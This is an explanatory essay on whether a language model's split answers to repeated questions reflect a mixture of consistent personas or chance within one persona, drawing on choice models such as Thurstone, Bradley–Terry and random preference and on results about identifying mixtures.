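# Telling a mixture of personas from randomness within one persona in language model choices

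## What a split between answers can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and they do not always give the same answer to the same question. If someone asks a model the same question in 100 separate conversations, it may choose option A in 70 and option B in 30. These shares are the model's choice split on that question.

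A language model may answer the same question differently across conversations for either of two reasons. In a persona mixture, the model produces several characters, or personas, each of which chooses consistently, and different conversations express different personas. In within-persona randomness, the same persona appears in every conversation and answers the question partly by chance.

Researchers have argued for both readings. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had a model rate people's abilities from short sentences, 20 times per prompt, and concluded that variation across runs is "noise around a single fixed judgment". Their data hardly support this conclusion because the model barely varied, giving every sentence containing "only" the top rating in every run. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language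 model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items, and attributed the inconsistencies to several rankings, each internally consistent.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this loop. If the prompt asks for a bare letter, a single draw determines the answer, for example between "A" with a probability of 0.7 and "B" with 0.3. If the model writes out some reasoning first, the answer depends on hundreds of draws, and an early one can affect all the later ones.

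Each new conversation starts from the prompt, with no text from earlier runs, so repeated runs are independent draws from the same distribution.

The size of a split also depends on the temperature setting. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of AI-written code, explains that temperature 0 means always taking the most probable token, while higher temperatures flatten the distribution and give unlikely tokens more of a chance. For a one-letter answer, temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a 70/30 split at temperature 1 becomes roughly 84/16 at temperature 0.5 and 60/40 at temperature 2. The figure of 0.7 therefore describes a model at a given temperature. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, worked with nine models that offer no temperature control. Temperature 0 also does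 not guarantee identical output in practice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced distinct texts in about 24% of exact repeats at that setting, though two texts can differ in wording and still make the same choice.

Many questions produce no split. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, collected verdicts on 240 short moral stories from eleven leading models, with 21 draws per story. Even in the three models that a user's contrary opinion swayed most, all 21 draws agreed on at least 175 stories. They calculate that 21 matching draws are still compatible with a second answer given up to 13% of the time. Models also differ a good deal in how much they vary from run to run. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on tests of cognition, found that repeated runs of GPT-5.2 showed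 72% of the variability among human participants, against 10% for Claude Opus.

A random draw can settle which character a conversation expresses, and it can also settle what a given character answers. So the fact that every answer comes from a random draw doesn't show that a split is just sampling noise.

### Personas, simulators and the Assistant

Here, a persona is a stable pattern of answers, like those of a single character, that a model can produce across many questions. Spanning many questions is essential to this definition. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have no logical bearing on the number of states, but the same kind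 of speaker would give both answers.

A text predictor contains characters because developers first train it on text by a wide range of authors, real and fictional, and predicting that text well requires working out what sort of person is speaking and what such a person would say next. The idea that a model is therefore a simulator of many characters owes most to "Simulators", a long blog post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The 2023 role-play paper draws heavily on that post, as Shanahan acknowledges in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work.

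Shanahan and colleagues use "simulator" for the model together with the sampling loop, and "simulacra" for the characters it can generate. In their account, a chatbot has, at every point in a conversation, a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than one role chosen in advance. They call this distribution a superposition, and it narrows as the text grows. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer, and to a player of twenty questions who never picked an object.

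They offer the vocabulary as a way to describe behaviour and take no position on whether a model explicitly represents characters anywhere inside it. They discuss only base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be helpful and safe. They also do not insist on the superposition picture, because they think the simpler image of an agent playing one character works well for some purposes.

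The restriction to base models matters because the systems people use have also gone through post-training, the stage after text prediction. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) accepts the idea of a distribution over characters but points out that the distribution is far from even. Post-training installs a default character, the Assistant, and a chatbot normally answers as that character.

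Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, describe a persona selection model. In their account, text prediction gives a language model a distribution over personas, and post-training acts like evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each training example raises the weight of personas that would have given the desired answer and lowers the weight of the others. After post-training, the language model still has a distribution over possible versions of the Assistant, and both chance and the prompt affect which version appears in a given conversation.

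Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona, that a chatbot always stays in character, or that personas explain everything a chatbot does. They leave open how complete their account is.

So neither account predicts a persona mixture on any particular question. If post-training has squeezed the distribution down to nearly one version of the Assistant, a 70/30 split has to come from that one persona answering partly at random. If several versions survive with real weight, the split may mark the border between them. Both possibilities fit one formula, a simpler form of the one in *R²A* (2026), a paper on making models hold a persona:

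P(A | prompt) = Σₖ πₖ · P(A | prompt, persona k)

Here πₖ is the mixing weight of persona k, meaning the share of conversations that express it, and the last factor is the probability that this persona answers A. *R²A* presents its formula as a description of the model's overall behavior, which does not require one part of the network to pick a persona and another to act it out.

### Three routes to 70/30

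Suppose a model must choose between A, reporting a colleague who pads expense claims, and B, keeping quiet, and it chooses A in 70% of runs. At least three quite different explanations would fit this result.

In case 1, a single persona says A, that is, reports the colleague, with probability 0.7. In case 2, 70% of conversations express a persona that always says A, and 30% express one that never does. In case 3, half the conversations express a persona that says A with probability 0.9, and half express one that says A with probability 0.5.

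| Case | Mixing weights | Chance of A in each persona | Overall share of A | Variance due to persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 and 0 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 19% |

The last column comes from scoring A as 1 and B as 0. The variance of the answers is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in every case, but its sources differ. In case 3, the two personas' averages are 0.2 above and 0.2 below the overall average, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The other 0.17 comes from chance within the personas. The difference between the personas therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variance, which is a little surprising because a persona that nearly always reports seems very different from one that reports half the time.

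Besides these three cases, any set of personas whose chances of A average 0.7, weighted by how often each appears, gives the same split. Asking this one question another ten thousand times would only measure the 0.7 more precisely.

The number means different things in the two cases. In case 1, it is fair to say that the model leans towards reporting, with a strength of 0.7. In case 2, neither persona has this mild leaning in any conversation. One is certain that the colleague should be reported, and the other is certain of the reverse. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives one sampled response, so individual users can get materially different advice even when the average looks stable.

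Which case applies also affects what can be learned from a single answer. In case 1, a B on the expense question is a chance event, so it doesn't help predict the rest of the conversation. In case 2, a B shows which persona is answering, and that persona may also be lenient about tax or plagiarism. To get fewer B answers in case 1, a developer would have to shift the leaning of the only persona. In case 2, making the second persona rarer would be enough, but that would also change the model's answers to other questions.

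None of this requires a view about what, if anything, a model experiences. Chawla and colleagues say they use "preference" in an "as if" sense, meaning only that the choices look as though a preference ordering had generated them. The word "persona" should be used in the same limited sense.

### Order, labels and wording

Some variation comes from the order of the options, the letters attached to them, and details of phrasing, rather than from the model's character or uncertainty about the answer.

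Models can favour an answer because of its letter alone. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, reviews this literature and cites a finding that 43 models favoured the label "A" even when researchers shuffled which option carried it. It treats it as settled that large effects exist, but their direction as disputed. The effects may also be smaller in the newest models. Huang and Zhang measured an overall pull towards the first option of only 2.1 percentage points, though it was larger in some models and formats. Models can also favour the word "yes" or "no". Huang and Zhang asked whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the two, so any surplus or shortage of "yes" across the pair is a bias towards one of the words. In an extreme example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether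 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then corrected itself within the same reply. They trace this to a strong bias towards "no" on simple arithmetic questions, and concede that it does not look much like the behaviour of any person.

A habit of this kind usually does not cause a split when the prompt is fixed, because it shifts the probability of A by the same amount in every run. It becomes a source of variation when researchers shuffle the options, which is good practice. Suppose a model picks "report" every time that option comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If both orders are used equally often, the overall share of "report" answers is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. In the pooled data, the order of the options then determines how likely each answer is, as the persona would in a mixture.

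Researchers disagree about what such habits mean. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that they express indifference. On their account, a model with no preference must still answer and always says "A", so averaging over both orders correctly gives 50/50. They show that models of choice with one score per option fit much better after this averaging. The better fit is a good reason to average, but it is weaker evidence for indifference, because a habit of saying "A" whatever the options are would also average to 50/50.

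A prompt's wording or structure can affect a model's verdict more than chance does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum. Running the same prompt again produced disagreement in 4–13% of cases, depending on the model. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, but retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. Verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time when the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict or the instructions moved to a different part of the prompt.

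The effects of wording are also hard to distinguish from a change of persona. Under the persona selection model, telling a story in a different voice gives the model new evidence about what kind of conversation it is in, so it may bring out a different version of the Assistant. Order effects seem less likely to come from personas. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which had a small model answer surveys as members of various social groups, found that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened whether the persona came from a prompt or from extra training, and the paper attributes the shift to the underlying model.

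Researchers can deal with this by deliberately varying these features and recording the variations. Chawla and colleagues presented every pair of items in both orders, with four wordings and random labels, and then repeated their analysis with wording and order held fixed.

Even good records may not distinguish between the explanations, because real splits can combine them. The earlier model, which always picks "report" when it comes first and picks it 40% of the time when it comes second, could be a single persona with a strong order habit. It could also be a mixture in which 40% of conversations express a persona that always reports the colleague, and 60% express one that has no view and takes whichever option comes first.

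## Noise around one utility versus a distribution over preferences

People also give different answers when asked the same question twice, and psychologists and economists have modelled this for about a century. Most of their models are one of two kinds. A noisy-utility model gives each option a fixed score and adds fresh noise at each choice, much as a single persona might answer partly by chance. A random-preference model draws a ranking of the options at random and then follows it without error, much as a conversation might express one of several consistent personas.

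*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes two standard readings of the probability of choosing i over j. Economists who study demand interpret it as the share of a population that prefers i, while psychologists interpret it as how often one individual picks i. It is unclear which reading applies to a language model, because separate conversations could resemble members of a population or repeated answers from one individual.

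### One score per option

Let u(i) be the score, or utility, of option i. At each choice, a noisy-utility model adds a random error ε to every score and picks the option with the higher total:

P(i over j) = P(u(i) + εᵢ > u(j) + εⱼ)

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normally distributed errors in 1927. If all the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, his model becomes

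P(i over j) = Φ( (u(i) − u(j)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the very similar logistic one:

P(i over j) = e^u(i) / (e^u(i) + e^u(j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(i) − u(j)))

Equal scores give a 50/50 split, a gap of 0.85 gives 70/30, and a gap of 3 gives 95/5. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived the same formula in 1959 from a condition on the choices themselves. The condition, as He and Natenzon explain, is that a cycle of choices (i over j, j over k, k over i) is as probable as the reverse cycle. If this holds for every set of three options and no choice has probability zero, a Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly.

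In all these formulas, the choice probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Economists call such models Fechnerian, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes them as the most widely used way to estimate people's attitudes to risk.

### A ranking drawn at random

A random-preference model has no errors. It assigns a probability μ to every possible ranking of the options, and the chance of choosing i over j is the total probability of the rankings that put i higher:

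P(i over j) = Σ μ(ranking), summed over all rankings with i above j

The general form goes back to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). In *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories* (1995), Loomes and Sugden developed it into an account of individual decisions under uncertainty, as an alternative to two existing models of error. They showed that the same theory of preferences can yield very different predictions depending on where the randomness enters.

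The central assumption of random preference models, as Braga summarises it in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, is that each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for each decision. A mixture of personas differs only in that the persona, and with it the ranking, lasts for a whole conversation. When each conversation contains only one question, the two produce the same data. A good fit for a random preference model therefore doesn't establish that there are several personas. One persona that thought about honesty in some runs and loyalty in others would also look like a chooser with several rankings.

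Either family can also include a tremble, which is a small constant chance α of ignoring the options and choosing blindly. For a chooser with a single ranking, this gives

P(i over j) = 1 − α/2 if i ranks higher, and α/2 if it ranks lower

Unlike noise around a utility, a tremble produces the same error rate for choices between nearly equal options as for obvious choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) proposes an index of how rational a pattern of random choices is. More trembling lowers the score only up to a threshold somewhere below α = 0.5. Beyond that threshold the score rises again, because someone who picks evenly among all the options may be indifferent between them.

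### Two meanings of "random utility"

Both families are called "random utility", which has caused some confusion. In economics, a random utility model usually means any model with a probability distribution over rankings. He and Natenzon define it this way, as do Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* A population of consistent personas fits this definition.

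Many AI papers use "random utility" to mean one utility plus noise. Chawla and colleagues reserve it for models that compare fixed scores after adding independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) errors, which are drawn independently from the same distribution. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, likewise split utility into a systematic part and an error term. Some economists avoid the ambiguity by using longer names. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) contrasts "i.i.d. additive random expected utility", which adds errors to one utility function, with "random expected utility", in which the utility function itself is random.

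When Chawla and colleagues report that no random utility model explains their data, they are rejecting models that give each option one score and add i.i.d. noise. The mixture of rankings they propose instead is also a random utility model, as economists use the term.

Under the wider definition, a distribution over rankings can reproduce any pairwise data from a noisy-utility model that adds one random error to each option's utility and sorts the options by the totals. Each set of errors produces a ranking, so repeated draws produce a distribution over rankings with the same pairwise choice shares. The two models' predictions differ only when the mixture is restricted to rankings that a coherent persona might plausibly hold.

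### When one option is plainly better

Suppose a language model must choose between giving €100 and giving €110 to the same charity, at no cost to anyone. Personas may disagree about whether the charity is good, but all those that approve of it will prefer the larger gift. If every ranking in the mixture puts €110 first, a random-preference model never chooses €100, but a noisy-utility model sometimes does. With a utility gap of 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry formula, the noisy-utility model chooses the smaller gift 47.5% of the time.

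A noisy-utility model can predict fewer bad choices only if the utility gap is larger. A gap of 5 would cut their share to 0.7%. But if €10 is worth 5 units of utility here, it should be worth a similar amount elsewhere, so choices between €100 for this charity and €150 for another should hardly vary either. The most informative result would be finding a model that never errs on small, obvious improvements but splits 70/30 between options of different kinds.

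In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) had participants answer each decision problem twice. Some problems included a dominated option, one worse than its rival in every relevant respect. Participants rarely chose these options, and the model with noise around one utility predicted that they would do so more often than they did. Random preference could not explain the few dominated choices that did occur, and a model with a constant error rate generally performed poorly.

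Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared combinations of these models on two samples of 46 people, who each made 90 pairwise choices. Random preference with a tremble added fit best. A low, steady rate of dominated choices would therefore be weak evidence against a persona mixture, since a small tremble can account for it.

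The two families also have different implications for attitudes to risk. *Risk Aversion Reversals* proves that, in Fechnerian models, there are always some choices between a safe and a risky option in which the more risk-averse of two people takes the risk more often. In its example, this happens even though Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and her choices are less noisy. Giving each person a different kind of noise doesn't remove the reversal. Under random preference, if a chooser takes the safe option whenever the ranking drawn is risk-averse enough, making risk-averse rankings more common can only raise the share of safe choices. The same split of choices can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which of two language models is more cautious, depending on which family is assumed.

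### Strong stochastic transitivity

Noise around a utility also limits which combinations of choice shares are possible across pairs. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 80%, i must beat k at least 80% of the time.

Any noisy-utility model with i.i.d. errors satisfies this condition. If i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, then u(i) ≥ u(j) ≥ u(k), so the gap between i and k is at least as large as either of the other two. A larger gap always means a higher choice probability, whatever the noise distribution.

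A distribution over rankings need not satisfy it. He and Natenzon retell the statistician L. J. Savage's story about a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still cannot decide between it and the pony.

Suppose the child always prefers the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, but ranks the pony below both bicycles 50% of the time, above both 48% of the time, and between them 2% of the time. The plain bicycle then beats the pony 50% of the time. Since the bicycle with the bell always beats the plain one, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to beat the pony every time, but it does so only 52% of the time. Some mixtures violate transitivity further and produce cycles, in which i usually beats j, j usually beats k, and k usually beats i.

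Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than i.i.d. noise allows in nearly every combination of language model and task that they tested. They state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the condition. This is correct for Thurstone's model with equal variances, but the model can violate the condition if some options have noisier scores than others, so a violation does not by itself show a mixture.

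Take three options, X, Y and Z, with independent, normally distributed scores. Their means are 1, 0 and −0.1, and their standard deviations are 0.3, 0.3 and 5. The chance that one beats another is Φ of the difference in means divided by √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²):

- X beats Y with probability Φ(1 / 0.42) ≈ 0.99.
- Y beats Z with probability Φ(0.1 / 5.01) ≈ 0.51.
- X beats Z with probability Φ(1.1 / 5.01) ≈ 0.59.

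Strong stochastic transitivity requires a probability of at least 0.99 for the last pair. The chooser has a single utility and a single order of average scores, and the violation arises only because it is so uncertain about Z.

The following mixture of error-free rankings gives the same shares to two decimal places:

| Ranking, best first | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 51% |
| X, Z, Y | 8% |
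| Z, X, Y | 40% |
| Z, Y, X | 1% |

No amount of data on these three pairs, asked in separate conversations, could tell the two apart.

Unequal noise is a realistic possibility for language models. In one task, Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and a model can presumably recall some half-lives better than others. Noise may also be unequal in human perception. In an experiment that He and Natenzon describe, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prisoners in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The prisoners chose a slightly larger rectangle over a similarly shaped one 85% of the time, but over a differently shaped one only 67% of the time, even though the two smaller rectangles had equal areas and split 50/50 against each other. This violates strong stochastic transitivity. Since the question has a correct answer, the violation probably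 comes more from the difficulty of comparing different shapes than from conflicting preferences.

A weaker condition would be harder for a single utility to escape. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that i beat k more often than the smaller of the other two rates, or that all three rates be equal. He and Natenzon prove that choice data satisfy it exactly when some formula of this form fits them:

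P(i over j) = F( (u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j) )

Here F is an increasing function and d is a distance between the two options. Thurstone's model belongs to this class whatever the variances, even if the errors are correlated, with d equal to the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. The example above passes, because 0.59 is more than 0.51. A genuine majority cycle would fail and would rule out all these models, but it wouldn't prove that there are several personas. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that a chooser who compares options on several dimensions can also produce cycles.

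### What the variances in *Utility Engineering* can mean

*Utility Engineering* fits a Thurstone model with unequal variances to the choices of language models. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. An algorithm selected the most informative pairs, because asking about all of them would have been expensive. The fitted model gives each outcome o a mean μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and treats the scores of different outcomes as independent:

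P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Chawla and colleagues cite this work as an example of the i.i.d. approach that their test rejects. But the model in this work gives each outcome its own variance, so a violation of strong stochastic transitivity isn't evidence against it.

A high variance means that comparisons involving an outcome are closer to 50/50 than its mean would suggest, but it doesn't show why. Suppose the outcome is that AI systems gain the right to own property. A single persona might be unsure what to think of it and score it anywhere from strongly positive to strongly negative. Or half of all conversations might express a persona that always scores it +5, and the other half one that always scores it −5. The mean would then be 0 and the standard deviation 5, even though neither persona is uncertain. A habit of favoring the option in a particular position could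 also raise the variance, because Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders before fitting. Comparing the outcome with others across a wide range of scores might show two clusters of opinion, but the fitted model uses a single bell curve for every outcome.

The assumption of independence also prevents the model from representing a common kind of disagreement. Some personas might love the charity and others loathe it, while all of them prefer a €110 gift to a €100 gift if money is to go there at all. The two outcomes might have means of 1.1 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 5 each. The formula then gives a probability of Φ(0.1 / 7.07), or 51%, of choosing the larger gift, even though every persona prefers it. A persona's opinion of the charity should affect its scores for both gifts, but the model treats those scores as independent.

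Mazeika and colleagues report that preference cycles became rare as models grew, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, and that the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately. These results are good evidence of a stable majority ranking. They provide little information about the source of the remaining variation, because the accuracy measure uses only the majority answer to each comparison, so a 70/30 split counts the same as 99/1. If 70% of conversations expressed one consistent persona, that persona's choice would be the majority answer in every comparison, whatever the other 30% preferred, and one set of utilities could predict all the majority answers.

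They also trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict a mean and a variance for each outcome. In larger models, the probes' outputs predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted values did. That suggests the activations carry information about how the model will choose, but this information could be there whether a topic divides personas or is hard to judge.

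### Utility read from token probabilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, begin with the step in which a language model picks a token. The network gives every token i a raw score uᵢ, called a logit, and the standard softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities at temperature τ:

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

Sampling from a softmax at temperature τ is mathematically equivalent to adding an error τεᵢ to each logit and picking the highest total, where the εᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so the choice between the letters A and B in any one prompt follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

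This equivalence holds whatever produced the logits, so it doesn't prove that language models are noisy utility maximisers. A 70% chance of A corresponds to a logit gap of 0.85 at temperature 1, whether the network has one persona with a weak preference or is averaging over two with strong, opposing preferences. Testing for a utility maximiser requires checking whether the logits from many different prompts are consistent with one stable utility for each option. Buchanan and Foster treat the conditions for a stable utility as hypotheses to test.

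The researchers tested twelve models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, and the model replied with a single letter. For seven models with public weights, they read the exact logits and needed no repeated sampling. For the others, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers in isolated sessions. They also swapped the labels and corrected for position wherever a test allowed it.

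| Condition | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability falls on the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal shares | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk gets the larger share | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, a usually beats c | 0.857–1.000 |
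| Continuity | A gradual change from a worse to a better portfolio passes through a 50/50 point | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio, worse than both, leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

A model passes the monotonicity test whenever it picks the better portfolio more than half the time, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The values that Buchanan and Foster fitted for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, imply that it would choose a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation over a plainly better one with 12% and 25% about 46% of the time. For Gemma 4 the figure is about 1%. Both figures are extrapolations, because the fitting data contained no pairs of this kind. If they are roughly right, Llama's choices look much more like noise around a utility than like a mixture of investors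 who all want more return and less risk. Those investors would pick the worse portfolio only when choosing at random, and they would have to do that about 92% of the time to match Llama's 46%.

The reflexivity scores are low because the models tend to favour a position or letter. When the two portfolios were identical, several models chose the same letter almost every time. This supports the view in *Utility Engineering* that a model can express indifference by consistently choosing the same letter, at least when the options are equal.

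The failures of independence are evidence against both families. If a model never chooses the third portfolio, every persona in a mixture can rank it last, so removing it should change nothing. Under Bradley–Terry noise, removing it also should not change the odds between the other two. Yet Gemma 4's score of 0.122, if it applied to a single comparison, would mean that the odds changed about fifteenfold. Economists have found a related effect in people, called the attraction effect, in which adding an option increases the share of an existing one. No distribution over fixed rankings allows this. Aguiar and colleagues found the effect at one of three levels of difficulty in an online experiment with 2,135 people, and rejected the economists' random utility model for their data as a whole. In language models, the extra line most likely changes how the model reads the prompt. Buchanan and Foster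 note that models with strong position biases tended to have the largest failures.

Despite these failures, one simple utility function described the choices well:

V = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

All twelve models had a positive β, which means they were averse to risk, and the largest β was nearly four times the smallest. In the seven models with public weights, differences in V explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps after the correction for position.

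The good fit is also modest evidence against a mixture of investors with sharply different risk attitudes. If 70% of conversations expressed one error-free risk attitude and 30% another, the logit for the majority's choice would be 0.85 higher on every pair where the two disagreed, however much the portfolios differed in risk and return. Buchanan and Foster instead found that the logit gap grew fairly steadily with the difference in utility. However, portfolios described by two numbers give personas little to disagree about, and the same models might show quite different patterns on moral questions.

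## What answers from separate conversations can reveal

If each conversation with a language model contains only one question, a researcher can't tell from the answers whether they come from a mixture of personas or from randomness within one persona, unless the researcher assumes something about how each persona chooses. Asking more questions or repeating each one more often doesn't change this.

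### One question, many runs

Let p be the overall chance of A, averaged over the personas by their mixing weights. Because separate conversations are independent draws, the probability of any particular sequence with a answers of A and b answers of B is

p^a × (1 − p)^b

The weights and the personas' separate chances affect this formula only through p. Two explanations with the same p give every possible sequence the same probability, so no statistical test on these answers can tell them apart.

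More runs give a more precise estimate of p but can't show which mixture produced it. For a 70/30 split, the standard error falls from 4.6 percentage points after 100 runs to 0.46 after 10,000. Infinitely many mixtures have p = 0.7, including the three cases described at the start.

The share of A in batches of 100 answers has the same standard deviation, 4.6 points, whether the model mixes personas or one persona answers randomly. A mixture would add variation between batches if each persona lasted for a whole batch, but a persona lasts for only one conversation. Larger swings would suggest that something changed between batches, such as the developer updating the model.

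### Many questions, one per conversation

Suppose the model says "report" in 70% of runs about the colleague who pads expense claims, and also in 70% of runs about a colleague who cheats on tax. These two shares are marginals, because each describes one question alone. The joint distribution would give the share of conversations for each combination of answers, and it could take very different forms:

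| Explanation | Report both | Expenses only | Tax only | Report neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One persona, two unrelated chance answers | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| A strict persona and a lenient one, both error-free | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Three error-free personas, two of which excuse one offence each | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Each row gives 70% for expenses and 70% for tax. Since no conversation contains both questions, the data cannot show which row is right. Asking a thousand more questions, each in a separate conversation, would add more marginals but still not show how answers to different questions are related.

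Choices between pairs of options are a little more informative, because the same options appear in several pairs and a persona that ranks them must choose consistently across those pairs. Suppose i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, each 70% of the time. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these three results, so if every persona in a mixture follows its ranking without error, the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so no such mixture could produce them.

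Data that pass this test can still fit very different mixtures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example with four options:

| | Half of the rankings | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First mixture | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second mixture | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both mixtures, A and B split 50/50, C and D split 50/50, and A and B always beat C and D. But in the first mixture, the persona that prefers A to B also prefers C to D, while in the second it prefers D to C. Complete rankings of any three options would not distinguish the two mixtures either. A single persona that always puts A and B above C and D, and otherwise picks with equal probability, would also produce the same pairwise choice rates.

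### Counting equations and unknowns

A stronger assumption can narrow the possibilities. Suppose there are exactly two components, meaning two sets of choice probabilities that the model mixes, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. With scores u in one component, scores v in the other and a mixing weight π, the share of conversations that choose i over j is

P(i over j) = π / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)) + (1 − π) / (1 + e^−(vᵢ − vⱼ))

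Only differences between scores matter, so one option can have a score of 0 in both components. With n options, that leaves n − 1 unknown scores in each component, and the mixing weight brings the total number of unknowns to 2n − 1. Separate conversations supply one equation for each pair of options, or n(n − 1)/2 in all.

| Options | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
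| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 19 | 45 |

With four options, a researcher can usually change one unknown slightly and adjust the others to keep all six shares the same. A continuous range of mixtures then fits the data, so at least five options are needed. Identifying the mixture from five options depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, because a mixture of arbitrary rankings would have 119 unknown shares and the same ten equations.

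Even with enough equations, there may be more than one solution. Some equations may repeat information from others, and nonlinear equations can have several solutions. For example, x² = 4 is true for both x = 2 and x = −2.

### Two components and five options

In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled an open question by proving that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry components is generically identifiable from pairwise choices when there are five or more options. This means that, except in special cases, unlimited data would determine both sets of scores and the mixing weight exactly, though not which component to call the first.

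Their proof turns the shares into a system of polynomial equations. They show that if such a system has at least a certain number of solutions for nearly all parameter values, and exactly that number at one suitable test value, then it has exactly that number for nearly all values. The system for two components always has at least two solutions, the true one and a copy with the components' names swapped. They tested five options with strengths (e raised to the score) of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one component and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 in the other, and a mixing weight of 0.3. Using algebra software, they confirmed that this case has exactly two solutions. For each further option, they rearranged the new equations into a linear system that determines that option's score in each component.

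"Generically" allows exceptions, as long as they have measure zero. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on it. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contrasts generic identifiability with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions.

Pairwise choices never achieve strict identifiability for two or more components, however many options there are. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves this with components in which all options but one have equal scores. Choices between tied options split 50/50, so the only informative number is how often the remaining option beats the others. If it wins 70% of the time, the researcher can't tell, just as with a single question, whether two equally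 common components choose it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.8 and 0.6.

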